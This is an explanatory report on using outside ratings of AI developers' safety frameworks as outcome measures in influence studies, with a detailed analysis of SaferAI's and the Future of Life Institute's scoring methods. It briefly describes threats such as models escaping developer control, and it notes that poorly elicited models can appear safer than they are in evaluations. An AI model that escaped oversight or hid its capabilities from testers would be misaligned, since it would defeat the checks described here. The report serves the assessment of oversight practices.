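# Outside ratings of frontier AI safety frameworks as outcome measures in studies of influence

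## What do outside raters of AI safety frameworks do, and why would a study of influence use their scores?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or escaping its developer's control. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Several outside groups score or compare these documents and the practices around them. Their results look like ready-made data for studying whether the safety community (the network of researchers, non-profits and funders who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI) has changed what AI companies do.

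### What a framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Most later frameworks share its if-then logic. The developer names a few risk domains and sets a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections. The developer promises to test its models against these thresholds and specifies which safeguards must be in place once a model reaches each one. A governance section states who makes the decisions and who checks them.

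OpenAI's framework, for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits to not releasing such a model until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Safeguards must then be in place during development as well.

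The frameworks differ more than their shared logic suggests. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve published frameworks include deployment safeguards and some provision for accountability, and eleven cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model. But only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight give conditions for halting development. The frameworks also cover different risks, and Anthropic's and Cohere's barely overlap. Anthropic's, in the version METR compared, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research. Cohere's is largely about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

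In their frameworks, developers promise to run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. For biology, a developer might ask specialists to write questions about laboratory work and then compare the model's answers with those of experts. It might also run an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helps. According to METR, Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet using trials with novices, a test of how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark.

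A model's test results depend heavily on how hard evaluators try to draw out its full ability, which they call elicitation. A model that refuses to answer, or that has no access to tools, can fail a test it would pass under better conditions, and so appear safer than it is. METR found a commitment to elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

A rater might therefore record documentary form or substantive testing. Documentary form is what a developer has written down, whether or not anyone carries it out. Substantive testing means evaluations that the developer ran with enough effort and rigour to reveal what the model can do. A framework is direct evidence only of documentary form.

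### Seoul, and who has published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before governments asked for them at a summit in Seoul. There, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen organisations agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is fairly demanding for a voluntary pledge. Signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, assess how close their models came to them, explain how they would keep risks below them and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all.

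Magic, NVIDIA, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The table follows the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and adds two large developers that never signed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) singles out these two.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed and published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
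| Signed, no framework published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |
| Signed, published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| Did not sign, no framework published | Alibaba, DeepSeek |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no published framework. Its reviewers urge Mistral to publish "a full safety framework", which leaves open whether Mistral has already published a partial one.

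However, the lack of a published framework is only weak evidence that a developer does no safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai said it was doing so because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It had no published framework that required the delay. Some Chinese safety work also comes from organizations outside the usual list of companies. Shanghai AI Lab, which has state backing, published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

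Publishing a framework also doesn't show that a developer follows it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) checked the Seoul signatories and listed Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks, but it based this on the companies' own survey answers. It listed OpenAI's implementation as in progress and could not determine whether Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

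### The four rating efforts

Four outside efforts are most relevant here. SaferAI, a French non-profit whose researchers include Stelling and colleagues, reads the text of each published framework and gives it a percentage score. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade companies' overall safety practices, with frameworks as one of six domains. AI Lab Watch is a website that scores companies on a similarly wide range of practices. METR's comparison of common elements shows which provisions each framework contains but gives no scores.

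### What an influence study does with a score

An influence study asks how much the safety community changed what AI developers do. Nobody can run the history of the industry a second time without the community in it, so the study needs a stand-in for the history that did not happen. A simple design takes the stand-in from within the industry. The researcher sorts developers into a strong-tie group, with many links of staff, funding and collaboration to the safety community, and a weak-tie group with few. She then picks an outcome measure, the quantity on which to compare them, and takes the difference between the group averages:

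$D = \bar{Y}_{strong} - \bar{Y}_{weak}$

If the outcome were a score out of 100, and the strong-tie developers averaged 60 against 40 for the others, $D$ would be 20 points. To attribute those 20 points to influence, we must also assume that the two groups would have scored about the same if their ties had been the same. That is a lot to assume, because developers with strong ties may also be richer, or have more capable models and so more reason to test them. Either difference could produce a gap without help from the safety community.

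$D$ can also understate the safety community's influence. METR, which is part of that community, introduced the idea of a safety framework, and companies with hardly any links to the community have since published one. If the community influenced the whole industry, it influenced the weak-tie group too, and $D$ misses the part of the effect that both groups share. At best, $D$ measures the additional effect of close ties.

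A researcher studying influence needs an outcome measure, $Y$, and the obvious alternative to using ratings is to read and code hundreds of pages of policies and test reports herself. The ratings are public, and SaferAI also publishes the reasoning and quotations behind each of its 780 individual scores. The ratings are also designed for comparing companies. The Future of Life Institute wants to make companies' practices "visible and comparable" so that concern for their reputation leads companies to improve, and the press reports the results as a ranking, as in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

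Outside ratings are also repeated. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index since November 2024 and has kept its indicators, the items of evidence on which it judges a company, largely stable. A researcher can therefore compare how much each group changed between two editions, which is a somewhat better design because it removes any gap that was there from the start. The scores are already numerical, so a researcher can enter them into a spreadsheet in an afternoon. Between the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the July 2026 edition, xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 on a grade-point scale with a maximum of 4.3, while Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66.

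The raters, though, made their scores to inform regulators and the public and to press companies to improve. A score can serve those purposes well and still be a poor outcome measure.

### Six things an outcome measure needs

For the difference $D$ to say anything about influence, the measure behind it has to meet six requirements.

1. It measures the intended thing. If the study is about testing, a score that rewards promises will mislead: Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual place to report them.
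2. Different raters would agree. If one careful reader finds that a framework "partially" addresses a point and another finds that it "moderately" does, the developer's score depends on who happened to read it.
3. It means the same for both groups. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that Z.ai's rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment, so the same grade at an American company would be evidence of something else.
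4. It is not built from the supposed cause. A rater that gives credit for supporting outside safety researchers counts a tie to the safety community as though it were a result of that tie.
5. It responds to real change. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and METR now lists version 3.4.
6. It covers the developers that matter. SaferAI scores only companies with a published framework, which leaves out DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai.

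The fourth requirement, which is the easiest to overlook, is that the indicators not be contaminated. An indicator is contaminated if it partly records a developer's ties to the safety community as well as its safety practice. If a rating contained enough contaminated indicators, developers with strong ties would score higher than the others even if their practice were identical. The third requirement, that raters not be biased, is closely related. Rater bias is any difference in scores between the two groups that does not come from a difference in practice. It can be unintentional, for instance when a rater knows one group's vocabulary better than the other's.

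Disagreement between raters that affects both groups equally mostly adds noise, which is a problem with only a dozen companies but doesn't favour either answer. Contamination and rater bias are worse because they push $D$ in a particular direction, and adding more companies or editions doesn't remove them.

### An illustrative split

To show how these problems affect actual numbers, this report treats Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the strong-tie developers and all others as weak-tie. This split is an assumption for illustration, not based on any count of staff, grants or joint projects. A real study would have to make that count before looking at any scores. Otherwise the grouping could be circular. These three companies come to mind partly because they published frameworks early, and early frameworks are close to the outcome the study wants to explain.

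The split is also crude because it separates three companies from the rest, although ties to the safety community vary in degree. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, falls on the weak-tie side, but SaferAI helped it write its framework, which is a link to the safety community on any reasonable definition. A careful study would include one analysis with G42 in the strong-tie group and another without G42.

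The companies available for comparison also depend on the rater. SaferAI rates twelve companies, three strong-tie developers and nine weak-tie ones. The Future of Life Institute rates nine, the same three strong-tie developers and six weak-tie ones. Meta and xAI are the only weak-tie companies that both score. SaferAI's other weak-tie companies include Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and several smaller firms, while the Future of Life Institute's are Mistral and three Chinese developers.

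## How does SaferAI turn a safety framework into a percentage?

SaferAI's researchers score each developer's safety framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, then take a weighted average. No developer averages more than 34%, but these low scores depend a good deal on what the researchers chose as full marks.

### A standard from other industries

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, also at SaferAI, for how AI developers should manage risk. Campos and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power and banking, and on what AI companies had begun to do themselves.

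In this approach, a company first sets its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will accept. Ideally the tolerance is a number, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The company then picks measurable signs of how large the risk is, which SaferAI calls key risk indicators, and of how well its protections work, which SaferAI calls key control indicators. For an AI developer, a risk indicator might be a model's result on a test of hacking ability, and a control indicator might be the share of attempts to get around the model's safeguards that succeed. The company pairs a threshold for the risk indicator with a threshold for the control indicator, in the same if-then form as most safety frameworks. The approach adds a demanding requirement that the company show, from a model of how the harm would come about, that each pair of thresholds keeps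 the remaining risk below its tolerance.

The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension makes up a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and step-by-step models of how a risk could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers the risk tolerance, the paired thresholds, and the policy for halting development if protections fall short.
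- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and the monitoring of all of these.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who advises and challenges them, audits, oversight by the board, the company's culture and what it tells outsiders.

Within each dimension, the researchers set the weights by their own judgment of what matters most for managing risk.

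Stelling and colleagues describe the benchmark as aspirational and expect low scores, since AI developers have had far less time to build up such practices than airlines or nuclear operators. A high standard makes sense for showing regulators and investors what is missing, but it is a drawback in an influence study. All twelve developers score 0% on some criteria. For example, none states its risk tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability, and none promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Such criteria can't distinguish strong-tie from weak-tie developers. Because they still count towards the total, they lower every developer's score and make the differences between developers look smaller than they would on an easier test.

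The criteria also resemble some provisions of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Developers that sign the code have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's requirements. A developer might therefore raise its SaferAI score by complying with the code, and a researcher would have to rule that out before crediting the safety community with the improvement.

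### How the researchers mark a criterion

Each criterion has a checklist of things the framework should contain. The researchers look for passages that match the checklist and give the criterion one of seven marks.

| Mark | What the scorer finds in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial treatment, with sparse details |
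| 50% | Decent information and a structured approach, but important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail and only minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including attention to edge cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The possible scores are closer together at the ends of the scale because the researchers wanted to distinguish between no mention and a passing mention. This leaves large steps in the middle, from 25% to 50% and from 50% to 75%.

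SaferAI gives specific text higher scores than general text. Amazon has the highest score for security measures, 74%, because it described them in nearly three pages and named particular encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and scored 0%.

Firm promises ("we will") also score higher than permissions ("we may consider"). Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a risk materialises, which they can't do if the company has left itself free to do anything. But SaferAI doesn't deduct a fixed amount for a "may", and the scores are not always easy to reconcile with this principle. Four developers share the top score of 50% for their policies on halting development. They include OpenAI, which committed to "halt further development" at critical levels of capability, and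 xAI, which wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. Stelling and colleagues quote these words to help explain why Google DeepMind ranks just below Meta in their results, when other ratings put it above. Yet Google DeepMind scored 75% for the same sentence on the criterion about monitoring whether safeguards still work, the highest mark of all twelve developers. The mark may have been higher before Google DeepMind softened the wording, and the other developers may have written even less. Either way, the penalty for hedged language depends on the rater's judgment, so nobody could reproduce it by counting words like "may".

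On a few criteria, a developer can get full marks either by describing strong internal checks or by committing to have competent outsiders do the checking. SaferAI marks both routes and uses the higher mark, so that it doesn't penalise a developer for the route it picked.

One researcher first marked all the criteria in risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and a second marked governance. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between developers, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This is more care than most policy scorecards get. However, the reviewers started from existing marks rather than marking the text independently, and the paper contains no estimate of how often two independent readers would agree. A researcher who wants that figure would have to produce it, for example by having two people who haven't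 seen the scores mark a sample of the 780 developer-criterion pairs.

One person marked all twelve developers on each criterion, which helps when comparing groups of developers. A strict marker was probably strict with everyone, so her strictness mostly cancels out in the difference between group averages. Strictness can still distort a comparison between dimensions, because Anthropic's 49% in governance and its 21% in risk analysis, for example, come from different markers as well as different criteria.

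### One criterion from checklist to total

Under criterion 2.1.1.1, the developer should define a risk tolerance, at least in words, for all the risks it covers. According to the checklist, the framework should clearly state the maximum risk the company will accept in each domain. Expressing this as a scenario, an amount of economic damage, or a number of deaths is enough.

xAI's framework contains a passage that fits. For misuse, xAI puts figures on the harm it wants to prevent: over 100 deaths, or damage above $1 billion, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by terrorist cyberattacks on vital infrastructure. That is unusually concrete. But xAI also treats loss of control over a model as a risk, and it sets no tolerance there. The scorer gave it 50%.

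Meta scored 75%, the highest of any developer, because it describes catastrophic outcomes for each of its risk domains, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Google DeepMind scored 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe harm", and it explicitly declines to set a criterion for risks from misaligned models.

xAI's 50% then moves up through four levels of averaging:

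1. Two stricter criteria sit beside this one, with equal weight. One is that the tolerance is at least partly in numbers, and the other is that it combines a numerical severity with a numerical probability. xAI scored 0% on both, so its average for defining a tolerance is 17%.
2. That average counts for 80% of the section on setting a tolerance. The other 20% is for the process behind it, such as consulting the public or regulators. xAI scored 0% there, which leaves it at 13%.
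3. Setting a tolerance counts for 35% of risk analysis and evaluation. The remaining 65% is for turning the tolerance into thresholds, where xAI has 25%. Together they give 21%.
4. Risk analysis and evaluation is a quarter of the total.

The weight of the criterion in the final score is the product of the weights along the way:

$\frac{1}{3} \times 0.80 \times 0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.023$

Full marks would be worth 2.3 points out of 100, so xAI's 50% adds about 1.2 to its total. If another reader had given the passage 75%, the total would be 0.6 points higher. One such difference barely changes the total, but twenty in the same direction would move it by several points.

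Promises about evaluations make up less than an eighth of a SaferAI score. The criteria closest to dangerous capability evaluations cover whether the developer commits to drawing out a model's full ability, testing on a schedule, and letting outsiders repeat the tests. They belong to the monitoring half of risk treatment. That half makes up 12.5% of the total score and also includes criteria on monitoring safeguards, reporting results and spotting new risks after release. A researcher who cares mainly about evaluations would do better to use the scores for this group of criteria alone. Those scores still rate promised testing rather than testing that took place, and they range from 0% for Cohere to 64% for Anthropic.

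### The scores

The table gives the main results of Stelling and colleagues, in percent.

| Developer | Total | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 41 | 26 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 38 | 32 | 28 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 17 | 18 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 11 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 24 | 28 | 7 | 13 |
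| Amazon | 18 | 22 | 23 | 11 | 16 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 5 | 22 | 21 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 23 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Naver | 10 | 17 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Median | 18 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 17 |
| Peer ceiling | 51 | 75 | 54 | 47 | 28 |

Two developers are well ahead of the rest, and eight of the twelve score 20% or less. The order depends heavily on governance. Anthropic earns marks for having an executive responsible for its policy, consulting an outside trust, and letting staff report breaches anonymously. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, is the only developer with a dedicated risk committee of managers. If we average only the other three dimensions, OpenAI leads with 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42 drops from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

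SaferAI's equal weights make governance a quarter of the total, which is a reasonable default. Someone who thinks that companies under commercial pressure break promises unless somebody can stop them might give governance more weight, while someone who wants to know how well a developer understands biological risk might give it very little. If an influence study relies on the total, its results depend on the equal weights, whether or not it discusses them.

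Gaps of a point or two are not meaningful, because the paper's own figures are inconsistent. Anthropic has 34% in the summary table and 35% in the detailed breakdown, and Meta has 21% and 22%. In the discussion, the governance scores are 39% for OpenAI and 42% for G42, both four points higher than in the main table. Some of these figures are probably left over from an earlier round of scoring.

### What the peer ceiling shows

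Stelling and colleagues calculate a "peer ceiling" because companies with low scores could object that nobody could meet such an aspirational benchmark. For each criterion, they take the highest mark that any of the twelve developers achieved, then combine these 65 marks using the usual weights. The result is 51%, the score that a hypothetical framework would get if it combined the best passages from existing ones.

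So a developer could reach 51%, almost three times the median, by writing only what other companies have already published. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a developer outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They suggest that the frontier developers may have something to learn from the others, or that the others may find ambitious promises easier to make because nobody is pressing them to keep them.

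The second reading matters a lot for influence studies. If a smaller company can promise annual audits with little risk because few people will ever check, its high mark for auditing is weaker evidence of its practice than the same mark would be for Anthropic.

The ceiling is also a generous estimate, because the highest of twelve uncertain marks is more likely to reflect lenient scoring than strict scoring. Adding a thirteenth developer can raise the ceiling but not lower it.

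The published ceiling of 28% for risk analysis and evaluation looks like a mistake, though. It is exactly OpenAI's own score in that dimension. It could only be right if no developer had beaten OpenAI on any of the criteria there, and Meta did so on the very first, with 75% to OpenAI's 50%. The detailed table has ceilings for the two parts of the dimension, 23% for setting a tolerance and 48% for turning it into thresholds. With the paper's weights, these give

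$0.35 \times 23 + 0.65 \times 48 \approx 39$

and the overall ceiling rises from 51% to about 54%.

The overall change is small, but it weakens one of the paper's arguments. Stelling and colleagues contrast governance, where the ceiling is 55 points above the median, with risk analysis, where they put the gap at 11 points. They suggest that good governance practices exist and companies fail to adopt them, whereas good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. With a ceiling of 39%, the gap in risk analysis is 22 points. It is still the smallest of the four, so some contrast remains, but companies have twice as much room to improve their risk analysis by borrowing from each other as they would with the published gap.

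### Why the editions do not form a trend

SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, were a different kind of measurement. They scored six companies on a scale from 0 to 5, and xAI came last with 0, Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI reserved the word "strong" for grades above 4, and wrote in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that every company was far from that.

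The more important difference is in what the researchers read. In 2024 they used everything a company had made public, including published research and system cards, the reports that developers release alongside a model. For the later ratings they read only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change:

- A framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper or a model's report may describe something the company did once. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, in which people attack a model to discover new kinds of risk. The practice is missing from its framework, so a rater can't tell whether Anthropic still does it.
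- Some companies publish much more than others, and counting everything could favour the larger ones.
- Model reports vary so much in detail, even within one company, that it is hard to mark them consistently.

These are good reasons if the aim is to compare commitments fairly. But the excluded material is also where developers describe the tests they have run, so the change made the scores more consistent but less reflective of substantive testing.

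It also made the 2024 grades incomparable with later scores, even if they are multiplied by 20 to put them on a scale of 100. A company that had earned much of its 2024 grade through published research would lose that credit in the next edition, so its score could fall even if its practice and policy had not worsened. xAI moved from 0 out of 5 to 16%. An increase is at least plausible, because xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that gave the raters something new to grade, but it is unclear how much of the increase reflects a real improvement.

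The July 2025 edition looks like a safer starting point for a trend. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes how SaferAI had by then switched to rating frameworks and to using 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues state that they keep their method fixed over time. We can check this for five companies in two dimensions, because the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and its companion *Risk Identification* (2025) reproduce marks from July 2025. The table compares these with the paper's marks, again in percent.

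| Developer | Identification, July 2025 | Identification, paper | Analysis, July 2025 | Analysis, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28 | 26 | 26 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 32 | 34 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 | 22 | 31 | 21 |
| Meta | 33 | 23 | 36 | 27 |
| xAI | 5 | 22 | 31 | 21 |

All five developers' risk analysis scores fell. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the work, so the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were apparently the same both times. Those three companies' scores still changed by 2 to 10 points, and Meta lost 10 points in risk identification.

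At least part of the reason is that the criteria changed. In July, criterion 2.1.1.1 required the developer to define a tolerance for "most" risks, and in the paper it requires one for "all" risks. Meta's mark on this criterion fell from 90% to 75%, and xAI's fell from 90% to 50%. xAI also had a new framework, and the published marks don't separate the effect of that from the effect of the stricter wording. A study of changes between these editions would need to assume that marking alone can move a dimension's score by up to 10 points.

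Some score changes do have a clear cause in the framework's text. xAI's February draft committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI "may" give such experts fuller versions of what it publishes, and xAI lost marks on several criteria for outside checks. Google DeepMind had partly defined its threshold for automated AI research as double the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 replaced the number with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the company's mark for thresholds fell. The method does detect weakened commitments like these, as long as someone scores the new version.

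For Anthropic, Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. They chose it over the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published that December because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, after their assessment had closed. That version dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors carry on. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification is that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

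The weights allow a rough estimate of how much the loss of the pause commitment would lower Anthropic's total. The policy for halting development makes up a fifth of the part on thresholds. That part makes up 65% of a dimension that is itself a quarter of the total, so the policy's weight is 3.25%. Anthropic scored 50% on it. If SaferAI re-marked the framework and gave this policy zero but changed no other score, Anthropic's total would fall by 1.6 points, from 34% to about 33%. That would put Anthropic level with OpenAI, but the drop is smaller than the changes in Meta's scores while Meta's framework stayed the same.

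## How does the Future of Life Institute's panel reach its grades?

The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgment. Its staff compile evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts read it and choose letter grades. The panel can therefore consider much more than framework text, including the tests that companies ran on their models. Readers see the evidence and the average grades, but almost nothing of how the experts got from one to the other. SaferAI, by contrast, publishes a mark for every developer on every criterion, so readers can follow each step from a framework's text to its percentage score.

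### Six domains

The latest edition, Summer 2026, came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. The institute sorts its indicators into six domains, each of which counts for a sixth of a company's overall score.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, uplift trials, outside review and testing, rewards for finding flaws |
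| Current harms | 9 | Four sets of safety benchmarks, protection against fine-tuning, watermarking, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very advanced AI, monitoring of models used internally, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing policies and track record |
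| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, positions on regulation |

A domain's weight doesn't depend on how many indicators it has. Reviewers can weigh indicators differently, but if they weighed those within each domain equally, each indicator in safety frameworks would be worth 1/24 of the total (4.2%), and each one in information sharing would be worth 1/60 (1.7%).

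The institute borrows its framework indicators from SaferAI and part of its list of safety research from AI Lab Watch, but its own panel does the grading. Risk assessment is the domain closest to substantive testing. The institute defines it as covering "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", while the safety frameworks domain covers published documents. The overall score combines both domains with benchmark results, whistleblowing rules and lobbying, so the risk assessment grade alone would be a better choice for a study of testing.

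### How the institute gathers its evidence

The institute chose companies partly by their positions on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral joined the index for the first time. DeepSeek stayed in, although it no longer had a model in the top ten at the time of selection.

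The staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results, interviews, testimony and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing policies, and six are about outside testing before a model's release.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral said the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify.

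In this report's illustrative split, all three strong-tie developers answered the survey, but only two of the six weak-tie developers did. The panel therefore had more evidence about the strong-tie group, for reasons that may have little to do with how either group tests its models. Taking part in the survey is also an indicator under information sharing.

Answering the institute's questions doesn't always help a company. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and it got an F in risk assessment, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which gave no answers. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after the company had been using the model widely internally, and the published report lists this among the industry's weaknesses.

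The staff organise this evidence into a set of grading sheets for each domain. For each indicator, a sheet gives a definition, a reason for including it, the relevant laws and the facts about all nine companies side by side. Under biological and chemical risk, for example, the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 lists tests by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, long virology tasks and attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders. The entry for xAI's Grok 4.1 lists mostly question sets on topics such as faulty laboratory protocols and genetic cloning. For the models from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the entry is "Not Mentioned".

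That entry could mean that a company ran no tests or that it ran some and published nothing. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify companies' claims, so it assumes that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It leaves out some important practices, such as how much a company invests in protecting its model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

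The sheets also contain gaps and apparent errors:

- Meta's model, Muse Spark, had no results on any of the four sets of benchmarks, so Meta's grade for current harms had to come from the other five indicators.
- Google DeepMind's model has a score of zero on a test of social bias, which is one of five tests in Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark. Its average across the five appears as 0.87, which is the average of the other four. With the zero included it would be 0.70, so the zero probably marks a failed or missing run.
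- On another Stanford benchmark, AIR-Bench, Google DeepMind's average of 0.77 is lower than all four of the scores that supposedly make it up.

These slips may not have changed any grades, but a reviewer who accepted the zero as accurate would have judged Google DeepMind more harshly than the evidence warranted.

### The briefing on Chinese regulation

American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies operate under laws, draft laws and official standards. A reviewer who looked only for published policies might give a Chinese company no credit for something it does because its government expects it. To reduce this bias, the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a briefing on Chinese rules, with a summary for each domain.

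The briefing separates rules by how strongly they bind companies. Breaking national laws can lead to fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Technical standards are formally voluntary, but regulators refer to them when deciding whether a company has complied with the law. Drafts have no legal force, though companies may prepare for them early.

How much this helps a Chinese company depends on the domain. China requires companies to label AI-generated content, and the sheet on watermarking has a "Yes" for text from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but "None found" for Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral. The "Yes" is based on the legal requirement and the government's efforts to enforce it. The sheet cites no check of what the three companies' models produce, so a researcher who used the "Yes" as a measure of company practice would be measuring Chinese law instead.

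The briefing offers the Chinese companies much less in risk assessment. It reports that no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI. A draft Shanghai standard lists dangerous capabilities such as enabling biological weapons and self-replication, but it requires testing only for whether a model can help with cyberattacks. All three Chinese companies got an F in this domain.

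The briefing has no guidance on how much credit a law or a draft deserves. The institute writes that it is "not obvious" whether companies are more likely to follow their own voluntary commitments or draft rules, and it leaves the question to the panel. One reviewer might give a legal duty the same credit as a published policy while another ignores it. The institute could measure the effect of the briefing by withholding it from a random half of the reviewers, but with seven people the result would be very imprecise.

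The Summer 2026 sheets also summarise relevant American state laws and the EU's code of practice. The institute provides these summaries as context, not as grading criteria.

### How the reviewers choose a grade

The seven reviewers are volunteers. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Yi Zeng, who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. The others are David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Robert Trager. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. Each reviewer grades only the domains that fit their expertise.

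For each domain, a reviewer gives every company a letter grade from A+ to F and can add comments. The institute supplies a short description of each main letter so that reviewers apply an absolute standard rather than just rank the companies. In risk assessment, a C means "Partial assessments; uneven validity or elicitation; little external input; serious harms mostly controlled." An F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled."

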